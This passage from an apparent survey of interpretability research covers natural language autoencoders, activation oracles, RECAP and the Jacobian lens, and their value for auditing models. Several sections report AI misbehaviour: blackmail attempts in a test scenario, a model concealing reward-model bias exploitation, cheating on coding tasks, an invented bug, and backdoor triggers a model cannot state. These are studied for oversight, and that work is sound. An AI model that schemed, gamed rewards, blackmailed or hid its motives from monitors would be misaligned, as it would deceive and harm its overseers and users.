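*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, draft, October 2026) measures the second of these for one released NLA, built for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstructor turns each of several rival texts into an activation, and the test picks the text whose activation is closest in direction to the real one. This favors the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and the comparison uses the real activation, which a human reader never sees.

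In the easy version, the rivals were texts that the verbalizer had written about other conversations. The right text won all 320 comparisons, eight for each of 40 conversations. In the hard version, another language model made each rival by rewriting the right text to contain a false claim. For example, one text made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance, and the model changed only "trademark" to "copyright". Against rivals with one false claim, the right text won 60.2 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. With only 35 conversations, the 95 per cent interval runs from 47 to 73 per cent, so the true rate may be no better than guessing. Falsifying two or four claims made little difference.

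The geometry of reconstruction helps explain this result. To use invented numbers, suppose that the reconstruction misses the real activation by 0.60, and that one false word shifts it by 0.05 at right angles to this error. By Pythagoras, the new error is

√(0.60² + 0.05²) = √0.3625 ≈ 0.602

(The resemblance to 60.2 per cent is a coincidence.) A shift of the same size directly away from the real activation would have raised the error to 0.65. If the shift leans towards the real activation by more than about 2.4 degrees, the error falls and the false text scores better, so a small chance difference in direction can decide the comparison.

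Denamganaï measured these shifts as angles. Replacing one token turned the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost exactly at right angles to an existing error of 22 degrees. A rival text with one false claim increased the error by only 0.06 degrees on average, compared with about 24 degrees for a text about another conversation. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. Someone who used the error to detect false claims would therefore suspect an accurate paraphrase more than a false text that kept the original wording.

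The verbalizer and reconstructor might have developed a private vocabulary, which would put rival texts by an outside writer at a disadvantage. Denamganaï found little sign of this. When an outside model rewrote a text without changing its meaning, the reconstruction typically moved only 2 per cent of the way towards the reconstruction for another conversation. Shuffling the original words moved it 15 per cent of the way.

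A more serious weakness is that Denamganaï assumed the verbalizer's original text was true and made each rival by changing a claim in it. If the original claim was already false, the reconstructor had to choose between two false claims, and 50 per cent would be the right result. The draft also tests only claims that the conversation can settle, not claims about what the model plans or intends.

### How much of the text is invented

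Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evidence that reconstruction favours true claims. According to Šekrst and Geld, they removed single claims about the input from the verbalizer's texts and measured how much the reconstruction error grew. The error grew more when they removed true claims than when they removed false ones, and more when the false claims were related to the input than when they were unrelated. Both trends were noisy. If true claims help reconstruction more, training should gradually reduce the number of false ones, but the rate of confabulation stayed flat.

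Šekrst and Geld argue that this pattern is to be expected if the score rewards closeness to the activation. In the hotel example, a claim that the review is about a restaurant would be false, but it would bring the reconstructor closer to the right activation than a claim about tax law would. True claims about a text help most, on average, because they are usually closest to it. The experiment covered only claims about the input, so it can't show how the reconstructor responds to claims about what the model is doing.

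Many of the claims in verbalizers' texts appear to be invented. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to split the texts into claims and compare each with the passage that the model had read. In the four released NLAs they tested, the passage contradicted or did not support between 76 and 93 per cent of the claims. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the verbalizer's text called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

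The last two surnames are wrong but somewhat resemble the right one, as one would expect if close but wrong names help the reconstructor. The text also had the theme right, since the passage was about a man's real name. Lek and colleagues found this combination of right themes and wrong details throughout. For every released NLA, a judge that saw only the verbalizer's texts could pick the true continuation of a passage from ten options at least 96 per cent of the time. These findings support Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' advice to trust themes more than details, and suggest that few details deserve trust.

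However, the figures don't measure how often verbalizers are wrong about the model. A claim counts as unsupported if the passage neither states nor implies it. One verbalizer mentioned "rabbit" before Opus 4.6 had written the word in its poem. This test would probably have counted that claim as confabulation, although steering later supported it. True claims about a model's plans will often fail this kind of test, which is a reason not to treat 93 per cent as an error rate. The three names invented for one man are still errors.

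Zhang and Turner, whose work Denamganaï summarises, warm-started one NLA on implausible descriptions and another on ordinary ones. After training, the first reached an FVE of 0.68 and the second 0.70, but a language model judged only 0.7 per cent of the first NLA's claims plausible, against 7.6 per cent of the second's. An NLA whose claims are nearly all implausible can therefore learn to rebuild activations almost as well as one warm-started on ordinary descriptions. This is the best evidence so far for Šekrst and Geld's objection.

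In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims in a released NLA's texts, one at a time, to see which ones the reconstructor relied on. Only about 2 per cent of the changes made the reconstruction noticeably worse. Paraphrasing the texts did little harm, but masking their content words made the reconstruction far worse, so the reconstructor seems to use the gist of the text.

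Dingeto calls the 2 per cent a lower bound, and Denamganaï's geometry suggests it may be far too low. Increasing a 22-degree error by 0.06 degrees lowers the cosine similarity by only about 0.0004, while Dingeto's most lenient threshold required a drop of 0.02 on a rescaled version of that measure. A reconstructor could therefore respond slightly to most claims and still fail this test on nearly all of them.

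Lek and colleagues found the highest rate of invention, 93 per cent, in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the model that Denamganaï studied. Many of the claims that Denamganaï's experiment treated as true may therefore have been false before anyone changed them. The reconstructor may be almost insensitive to whether a claim is true, or the experiment may have given it few true claims to detect. In either case, the score gives a reader little help in deciding which sentences to believe.

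### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues also repeated the standard NLA training on three open models. As reconstruction improved, the texts became more informative, but they also contained more unsupported claims and more writing defects, such as repetition and contradiction. The correlation between the FVE and an index of these two problems ranged from 0.78 to 0.96.

They argue that asking the reconstructor for a single activation ignores some useful information. Suppose that an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1), and the verbalizer correctly writes "horizontal", which rules out two of the four. If the reconstructor guesses (1, 0), its squared error is 0 when that is right and 4 when the activation is (−1, 0), an average of 2. Without the text, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the verbalizer gets no reward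 for a description that is true and informative.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the text, and rewards the verbalizer when the text helps remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy is (0.5, 0.4), the original could easily have been (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the word "horizontal" indicates that it was (1, 0). In practice, the reward combines results from many levels of noise.

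| Model | Released NLA | Standard training, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | not tested | 81% | 73% |

The table gives the share of claims that the source passage contradicted or did not support. Flow-NLA's texts were about as useful as the standard ones for identifying a passage's properties and its continuation. They were slightly worse for predicting how two of the models would respond to a prompt, and slightly better for the third.

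Despite this improvement, most claims were still unsupported. Flow-NLA mainly kept confabulation from rising above its level after the warm start. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward still favours predicting the activation over staying true to the passage. A single language model gave all the scores. They also ran the NLAs differently, so they cannot attribute the whole improvement to the new reward.

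### Whether the verbalizer needs the activations

An accurate description reveals nothing new if it only repeats the model's input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tested two methods that preceded NLAs. LIT trains a verbalizer on the LatentQA questions. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no special training and prompts the model to complete a sentence about it.

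Earlier researchers had tested both methods by, for example, taking activations from a text that mentioned a country and asking which currency the country uses. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, without the activations. On average, the copy of Llama-3.1-8B answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 64 per cent for LIT and 38 per cent for Patchscopes. A copy of Ministral-8B scored 68 per cent, compared with 61 for LIT and 27 for Patchscopes. Good results on such questions therefore don't show that a verbalizer has revealed anything about the model's internals.

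A better test needs facts that the target model knows and the verbalizer doesn't. The researchers invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the target model on their biographies. The model learned these facts, but both verbalizers scored zero on all six kinds of question about them.

They then trained the verbalizer on the invented facts as well, and LIT's average rose to 24 per cent, on questions with at most ten possible answers each. Finally, they applied the trained verbalizer to a target model that had never seen the facts. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, because the target did not contain the facts. LIT averaged 27 per cent, apparently because the verbalizer was answering from what it had learned in its own training.

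The zero scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a model can know a fact that isn't in the activations researchers read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues read activations from the first 15 layers. In the version where the verbalizer also knew the facts, a simple probe trained on the target's activations did no better than LIT. The last experiment avoids this problem because the verbalizer gave answers that the target could not have supplied.

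They didn't test NLAs, but the same question arises because an NLA's verbalizer starts as a copy of the model under study and shares its knowledge. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that released NLAs mostly summarise their input. One model's reconstructor could use texts from another model's verbalizer, though this lost about 20 to 60 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning. Texts that work for two different models are probably mostly about the text both had processed.

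### Oracles that learn to overlook a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) gives evidence that verbalizers can reveal more than the text does and can fail in a new way. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word such as "leaf" or "moon" secret. Some copies gave hints without saying the word, and stricter ones refused to discuss it. The researchers then used an activation oracle, trained only on the original Qwen3-8B, to try to identify the word from each copy's activations.

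When the cooperative copies were giving hints, the oracle identified the exact word 93 per cent of the time. A good guesser might have done well from the hints alone, but the oracle's results remained strong when the researchers made the copies produce controlled or uninformative text. In those cases, it must have used information in the activations that a reader of the text would have missed.

Bersia and Gaintseva then trained oracles on the copies that had secrets. An oracle trained on the "leaf" copy was worse at finding "leaf" than an oracle trained on a copy with a different secret.

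| Oracle trained on | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for cooperative copies trained only on the word game. All the oracles did worse on stricter copies, and the differences between them were smaller. Training on the matching secret still gave no reliable advantage.

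A simple probe could still detect the secret word in the oracle's own activations, so the information had reached the oracle, but the oracle had learned not to report it. This may be because the word was present in nearly all of the oracle's training inputs and rarely helped it answer a question, so it learned to treat the word as background. A tool trained this way could miss whatever is most constant about a model, which might include a hidden motive.

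This doesn't always happen. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built an NLA from the misaligned Haiku itself, and it helped an auditing agent find the hidden motive. The two results don't conflict, because they used a different training method and a different kind of secret, but together they mean an auditor can't assume that training a verbalizer on the suspect model will help. A safer approach would be to plant a known secret first and check that the verbalizer can find it, then compare its answers with those of a verbalizer trained on an earlier version of the model.

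### Confidence from repeated samples

A verbalizer's text doesn't show which of its claims to trust. It would be more useful if it gave each claim a calibrated confidence, so that about 80 per cent of the claims marked "80 per cent" were true. One easy way to estimate confidence is to sample several texts from the same activation and count how many make each claim. If ten texts about the singer all mention a real name but each gives a different one, a reader should believe that the activation concerns a real name and ignore the specific names.

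But repetition measures only how consistent the verbalizer is. An oracle with a blind spot could omit "leaf" ten times out of ten, and a verbalizer that answers from its own memory may give the same wrong answer every time.

An auditor could correct for this by checking repeated claims against known facts. If only half of the claims about the input that appear in eight of ten samples are true, the auditor should read "eight out of ten" as 50 per cent confidence. This correction works only if the unchecked claims are about as reliable as the checked ones, and a verbalizer may confabulate more about a model's processing than about its input. Šekrst and Geld therefore suggest publishing the error rate on checkable claims and treating it as a minimum for the rest.

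Calibration also requires more than Denamganaï tested. Denamganaï only tested whether a true text scored above its rivals within one conversation, so a text could win with a low score in a hard conversation and lose with a high score in an easy one. A working monitor has to apply the same threshold to every conversation, and Denamganaï leaves testing a single threshold to future work.

### Training the model to be readable

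All of these remedies leave the model under study as it is. Dingeto argues that they can't fix the problem if the activation doesn't hold the facts in a readable form, and proposes training the model itself so that chosen information stays easy to find. The method, called RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of the model's layers during training. The model then minimises

ordinary language-modelling loss + w × the classifiers' loss

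where w sets how much the second term counts. If "refund" is one of the chosen words, a classifier has to tell from the activation whether "refund" appeared in the recent text. The model gets a lower loss if it keeps that information where a linear classifier can read it.

Dingeto first tried this on toy models that read stories and marketplace listings built from templates, so the truth of every claim was known. With standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in all five runs, in which the verbalizer used false words that the reconstructor relied on. An independent reconstructor that read the same texts relied on these words much less, at 8 to 23 per cent instead of 53 to 89. With RECAP, the codes disappeared, and new verbalizers stated the chosen facts almost perfectly. Tests on larger released NLAs have found little sign of such codes.

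The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model pretrained on real text. When Dingeto chose 64 words, RECAP barely reduced the model's ordinary performance. New probes that had no part in RECAP's training detected those words much more reliably in this model than in a control model. But when a new verbalizer named words as being in the text, it was right only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for the control.

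The probes were more useful for checking the verbalizer than the verbalizer was on its own. Given one true claim and one false claim about the chosen words, a probe on the RECAP model ranked the true one higher 96 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the control probe. Dingeto then simulated an adversary that could edit only the text, not the activation the probe reads. It replaced a true word with whichever false one most improved the reconstruction score, which removed about 87 per cent of the penalty for lying. The RECAP probe still ranked true words above the false ones 95 per cent of the time, while the control probe did no better than chance.

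RECAP works only for information that someone chose beforehand. On words outside the chosen list, its probe did no better than the control. RECAP also has to be part of the model's training, and the benefit fades within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning unless developers maintain it. A model may also store a fact without using it. In Pythia, changing the activations that held the chosen words barely affected behaviour. The method could make "refund" or perhaps "deception" readable, but it helps much less with a concept that nobody has thought of, which an open-ended description might still reveal.

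### Whether complexity should lower trust

RECAP replaces a complex reader with a simple one, which suits people who trust a tool less the more complex it is. A linear probe is only a list of weights and a threshold, while an NLA consists of two language models that contain broad knowledge of the world. If researchers need an interpretability tool because they don't understand language models, relying on two more of them seems odd.

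The evidence partly supports this argument. A probe can be wrong about whether a review expresses disappointment, but it can't make up a singer's surname or answer from a biography it has memorized. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues identify the wide range of text a verbalizer can produce as a source of unfaithful descriptions. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles show that a complex reader can also learn to regularly omit information.

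But people can test a tool's output without understanding the tool. The transcoder in the Dallas experiment is also a large trained network, yet Lindsey and colleagues used it to make predictions that Haiku's answers could have disproved. Simple tools, such as saliency maps, can mislead people too.

The reply is right about any claim that someone has tested. A false claim is no more likely to pass a good intervention because a language model wrote it. But an NLA produces claims much faster than people can test them. If each text contains nine claims, as the one about trademark compliance does, the 50 texts that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled from each transcript would contain about 450. Testing one claim in a hundred would leave over 440 that a reader can judge only by the tool's past accuracy. The complexity does matter for these untested claims, because it gives the verbalizer more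 ways to be wrong and makes its accuracy in one setting a poorer guide to its accuracy in another.

### Hypotheses for other methods to check

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues answer that an NLA's text supplies hypotheses that researchers can check with other methods, as they did with the Russian replies. On this view, a tool that is often wrong can still be valuable. If one hypothesis in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, an auditor finds a correct one about every ten hours, which may be much faster than searching without leads.

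This answer meets most of the criticism of the reconstruction score, provided researchers do the checks. Šekrst and Geld object that the advice is "sound exactly where it is least needed". Researchers can check a hypothesis about ordinary behaviour, but they can't observe whether a model believes it is being tested, and they have no record of a production model's hidden goals. A claim about either may remain a hypothesis indefinitely while people act as if it were a finding. Šekrst and Geld point out that Anthropic introduced NLAs to the public as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which doesn't encourage readers to wait for confirmation.

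They recommend reporting the two parts of a description separately, to show readers that the reconstruction score supports only the part that identifies the state. They also suggest a quick first check on the other part, which is to change the clause and run the reconstructor again. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score never supported the clause. If it does, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions, as in the "rabbit" and "mouse" experiment, and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

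This proposal weakens their own claim that no check exists in the cases that matter most. Researchers can test a claim about a belief without observing the belief, as long as rival descriptions make different predictions. To get different predictions, Denamganaï suggests steering a model into a known state while leaving the conversation unchanged. Anyone who sees only the conversation can then only guess the state, so a verbalizer that names it must be using the activation.

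When researchers measure evaluation awareness, the state they detect in the model might track benchmark formatting, as Šekrst and Geld say, or a belief about being tested. Natural examples could help settle which. Researchers could compare a real user's homework question, which looks like a benchmark item although nobody is testing the model, with a realistic office task that contains one credible sign of a test. The state should be stronger on the homework question if it tracks formatting, and stronger on the office task if it tracks a belief about being tested.

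## What a model can and cannot put into words

Steering and well-chosen test texts can show whether an English description of a state is right. They don't help if the state has no good English description, and an auditor would want to know how much of a model's processing is like that. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a model's processing that the model could put into words. Working mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, they found that this part is small but that much of the model's silent reasoning depends on it.

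### Words the model might say later

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a ranked list of tokens (words or parts of words). It measures how much a small change to an activation in a middle layer would change what the model writes, both at that position and later. A Jacobian is a table of such rates of change. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

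where h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's activation at the same position or a later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. To read an activation h, they then calculate

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the model's table for turning a final activation into a score for every token, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

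Suppose that raising the first number of a middle-layer activation by 0.1 raises the third number at the last layer by 0.2 in one passage and has no effect in another. The rates of change are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Suppose also that the middle layer's second number affects the last layer's third at an average rate of 0.5, and that the middle layer's third number affects only the last layer's first, at a rate of 1. For the hotel review's activation, (4, 3, 2), the lens predicts a third number of 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 5.5 and a first number of 2 × 1 = 2. If W_U scores "polite" by the third number and "Tuesday" by the first, "polite" scores 5.5 and "Tuesday" scores 2.

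An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to the middle layer, as if every layer stored information in the same format. In this example it would score "polite" at 2 and "Tuesday" at 4, so it would pick the wrong word. Gurnee and colleagues found that the two lenses agree closely in the last few layers, but that the logit lens becomes much less reliable in earlier ones.

The words the Jacobian lens lists are often not the next word in the text. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens gave "orange" across a range of layers and switched to the rest of "crookedly" only in the last few. Averaging helps separate what an activation generally makes the model likely to say from its effect in one passage. A third method, the tuned lens, is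 trained to predict the model's output from each layer. On a question that Claude answers by identifying Mars and then its colour, the tuned lens gave "red" from early on, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next word, which the researchers consider a point in its favour.

The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the network. The researchers don't know whether the lens fails to read those layers or the layers contain nothing that the model could put into words.

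### A small share of the activation

Each token has its own direction, and the model has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so combining enough of these directions could rebuild any activation, even if the words had nothing to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues instead ask how much of an activation they can rebuild from positive amounts of a few directions, usually 25 at most. They call everything that can be built this way the J-space.

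In the toy example, the direction for "polite" is (1, 0.5, 0). The closest multiple of this direction to the activation (4, 3, 2) is (4.4, 2.2, 0), which accounts for 83 per cent of the activation's squared length. In Claude, the J-space never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained.

About 25 token directions are typically active at once, but they represent fewer separate ideas. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, point out that several tokens may be facets of one object or scene. When Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the lens's top 25 at any comma, even counting all the middle layers together, and only one or two were at a single layer.

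Variance measures a signal's size rather than its importance, so English may still describe much of what matters in a model even though over 90 per cent of the variance is outside the J-space. The researchers also compared the J-space with SAE features. At most about 15 per cent of the features aligned with it, not counting those that only signal the next word. The features furthest from it mostly tracked grammar and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation, which an auditor would rarely want to read about. However, a feature for a concept that no single word names could also look unrelated to the J-space, so this comparison can't show that everything outside it is trivial.

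### Changing a silent step

To test whether Claude uses these words in its reasoning or they only accompany it, Gurnee and colleagues gave it the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Claude answers "8" without writing "spider", but "spider" appears in the lens at the middle layers. They then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions, so an activation with 5 of "spider" and 1 of "ant" would now have 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". They left the rest of the activation unchanged, and Claude answered "6".

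On 50 questions of this kind, swapping the unstated middle step for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Claude probably used the middle step to work out the answer, because swapping that step took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6", and the swap had supplied the answer directly, both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

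This shows that the directions affect the answer, but other directions for the same concept might work as well. The researchers therefore found the direction for each concept without using the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that involve it. They split this direction into the part inside the J-space and the rest, and swapped each part separately. In one task, Claude silently picked an item, such as a sport, and then named it. The other task used two-step questions like the one about spiders.

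| What the researchers swapped | Naming the item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space held fixed | no effect | 6% |

(A swap counted as a success in the first task if the new item reached Claude's five likeliest answers, and in the second if the matching answer became the likeliest.)

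The part of a typical concept inside the J-space made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the concept's variance in the first task and 10 to 15 per cent in the second, yet it produced most of the effect. Changing the rest of the concept can lead later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, which accounts for much of the 28 per cent in the second-to-last row. When the researchers prevented this, the effect nearly disappeared, as the last row shows.

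Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that replacing "France" with "China" changed Claude's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". In the full experiment, the method worked best for countries, succeeding in 42 of 48 swaps. Across countries, months, animals and number words, it worked in 76 of 192 cases, and it never worked for number words. Claude may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of them may not match the directions for words like "four". Either way, the finding that reasoning runs through words the model could say is well supported for only some kinds of concept.

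### Removing the words

The researchers also removed the J-space's contents by deleting the ten most active token directions at each position over a range of layers, except those for any word Claude was about to write. Claude's predictions on most ordinary text changed little. It still classified sentiment, found answers in a passage and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. With the heaviest version of the deletion, its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5.

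Claude did much better on school maths problems when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down the steps means it doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to show their work when they need to calculate to use a hint. A monitor who reads both the chain of thought and the J-space may therefore catch steps in one that are missing from the other.

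In another experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space while it read a question about the passage. Claude answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it carried on in fluent Spanish. Since "Spanish" appeared in the lens during all three tasks, an auditor who finds a word there can't assume that the behaviour they are studying depends on it.

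The researchers describe tasks like continuing a passage as automatic and tasks like naming an author as flexible. The distinction is intuitive at the extremes but doesn't predict every result. Anthropic says Claude can recall simple facts without its J-space, and the multiple-choice results support this. But without it, Claude did much worse on trivia questions that required it to produce the answer itself. Gurnee and colleagues admit that they can't predict whether a task will need the J-space, and suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need it. The claim that deliberate reasoning uses the J-space would then be true by definition, and an auditor would learn nothing new from it. The claim is informative only if someone can decide that a task involves deliberate reasoning before testing whether it needs the J-space.

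### What English can reach

These results are the best evidence yet that much of what supporters of English explanations want to read is available in words. Planning to deceive someone seems more like answering a two-step question than continuing a Spanish passage, because the model has to combine facts about its situation in a new way. If such plans run through the J-space, an auditor could find their main ideas without first learning any concepts that only machines have.

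The blackmail test supports this. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the test's emails, the lens gave words such as "leverage" and "threat", along with "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then removed the directions for about thirty tokens related to tests and fiction. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs before the removal and in 13 after it. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 per cent to 3 per cent.

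Removing directions that make a model likely to say "scenario" or "simulation" could stop it from mentioning its suspicion without removing the suspicion, so the fall from 71 per cent is only limited evidence that the suspicion went away. The change in behaviour is more informative because it suggests that the model had held back partly because it recognised the test, although it still refused in 93 per cent of runs, often on ethical grounds. Removing a similar number of unrelated words would help show whether the deletion simply made the model less careful.

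In one experiment, training a model in what to say when interrupted also changed what it did when nobody interrupted it. The researchers interrupted Haiku 4.5 during tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained it to answer with reflections on ethical principles. They then tested it without asking for any reflection. In one test, it had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. Training lowered its average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22, but had no effect on the untrained model. On a second test of deception, removing the directions for such words reversed only part of the improvement, so those words did not account for everything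 the training taught.

All these numbers come from Anthropic researchers studying Anthropic's models. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes an independent replication by Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on language model interpretability. He reproduced some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic has also released its code, and anyone can try the lens on open models on Neuronpedia. Gurnee and colleagues say they don't know how the J-space changes with a model's size, so the replication is particularly useful for anyone applying the method to a smaller model.

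### A list of words is not yet an explanation

The lens, like a probe, can't make up details the way a verbalizer can, because no second language model writes the text. Each word also comes with a direction that researchers can change to test it, so the lens combines English with direct access. After one calculation per model, the lens takes little computing to use.

But a list of words leaves a lot for the reader to work out. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" don't show how the three ideas are related, and some lists make no sense to anyone. In one audit of Opus 4.6, the model silently replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one. The lens gave "hiding" before the tool had returned its result. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the word to the instructions, which described the tool calls as private, but an auditor who saw only the word could also conclude that the model had planned the deception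 in advance.

The standard lens can also name only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" shows up as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words. The researchers therefore made directions for about 12,700 common words, using passages that lead up to each word. These worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. A further version trains a model to propose whole phrases. At an innocuous word in the blackmail emails, it produced "personal leverage over him", which is much closer to an explanation. This version takes much more computation and, like the word directions, may skip intermediate steps or miss concepts that have no settled phrase.

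A comparison with NLAs shows how hard it can be to interpret what the lens leaves out. An auditing agent judged 18 claims about Opus 4.6 that researchers had made with the help of an NLA. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four of the six transcripts. One of the exceptions was the conversation with the Russian reply. The lens gave no Russian-related words before "vodka", so the agent rejected the claim that Opus already took the user for a Russian speaker.

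The NLA may have detected information outside the J-space, or it may have inferred something the activation didn't contain. The lens may also have missed the information because the agent saw only 25 tokens from one layer. The training data behind the Russian replies partly supports the NLA. But the benchmark treated the NLA-based claims as correct, so it can't settle which tool was right about what Opus represented at that point.

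### Methods the model cannot report

Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens gave the intermediate results, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. It also gave "doubled", and swapping that word for "tripled" changed the answer to 70. An auditor could learn a good deal about the calculation from these words, but not how the model added 4 and 17, because 21 appeared already worked out and swapping the directions for 4 or 17 had almost no effect.

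This may help explain why Haiku described its own addition so poorly. If a model adds two numbers outside the J-space, it can report the sum but not the method, so it gives the method that people describe instead. Dehaene and Naccache similarly compare this with people, who often invent explanations of their own mental processes, though they add that researchers haven't yet documented this well enough for the J-space. The two experiments used different models and different sums, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

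Information that a model can't put into words, such as its own method, can still be easy for people to describe in English once they have found it some other way. For example, researchers described Haiku's method in a few sentences after tracing the circuit.

The J-space experiments provide little evidence about machine-only concepts, which are a harder problem. The lens finds directions by starting from the model's vocabulary, so it can't find a concept that has no word there. The experiments that split concepts into two parts don't test such concepts either, because they all used concepts with familiar names, such as China. They show that when a concept has a name, the part of it tied to words accounts for most of its effect. A concept like the half-disappointed, half-hedging one in the hotel example might appear as scattered words, such as "polite", "but" and "unfortunately", or might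 not appear at all.

Some evidence suggests that the lens misses part of what the model uses in this way. Gurnee and colleagues measured how strongly the network's next layer amplifies different directions, assuming that it amplifies those that many later steps use. It amplified token directions far more than random ones, but in the early middle layers it amplified some SAE features even more. They take this to mean that the lens only approximates the representations that the model shares between tasks. Someone who favours direct access could sensibly look for concepts without names among those features.

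### A trigger the model cannot state

Information that a model can't put into words is most worrying for oversight when it makes the model dangerous. Suppose tampered training data has taught a model to misbehave whenever its input has a certain harmless-looking feature. The model can't name this trigger when auditors ask, but a probe trained on its activations reliably separates inputs that contain it from inputs that don't.

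Claude's handling of line breaks shows how a model could use a trigger without being able to name it. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it starts new lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet no numbers appear in the lens, and swapping the directions for numbers in the forties with those for the sixties doesn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed its answer to 65. Asking the question brought the information into the J-space in this case, but it might not do so for an implanted trigger, particularly if training rewarded the model for responding to the trigger and never for describing it.

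A state can also be strong without being reportable. When the researchers added the direction for "lightning" to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an injected thought, Claude reported lightning. But in trials with many concepts, adding only the part of a concept outside the J-space produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength. Training a model to introspect might improve this, but only if it gives the model a way to reach information outside the J-space.

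A model may fail to state its trigger because it is unable to or because it is concealing it. The misaligned Haiku from the auditing experiment had learned to conceal that it exploited reward-model biases, but "reward" and "bias" still appeared in the lens when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23. Neither word appeared for a comparable model without the hidden motive. The lens can help with this kind of concealment because the model still has the concept in words. If the trigger acts through a well-practised routine outside the J-space, the lens may show nothing, and neither asking the model nor reading its chain of thought is likely to help. Gurnee and colleagues give this possibility as one reason not to rely on J-space monitoring alone.

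The probe has limits too, because auditors may not have the labelled examples they need to train it, and it responds only when the trigger is present. On other inputs, the model's knowledge of the trigger may be stored in its weights without showing up in any activation, in which case no method of reading activations would find it. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern in another model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Words like "secretly" appeared in the lens when the model received ordinary coding requests, but not when it received requests unrelated to code.

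A developer with a working probe can block the model's output whenever the probe responds, without knowing what the trigger is. But the developer needs a description of the trigger to find the tampered data or warn other developers. The auditors could work one out by studying the inputs that set off the probe, just as someone would learn a machine-only concept from examples. The trigger may turn out to be easy to describe in English, even though the model could never have supplied the description.

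## Explanations for auditors, monitors and users

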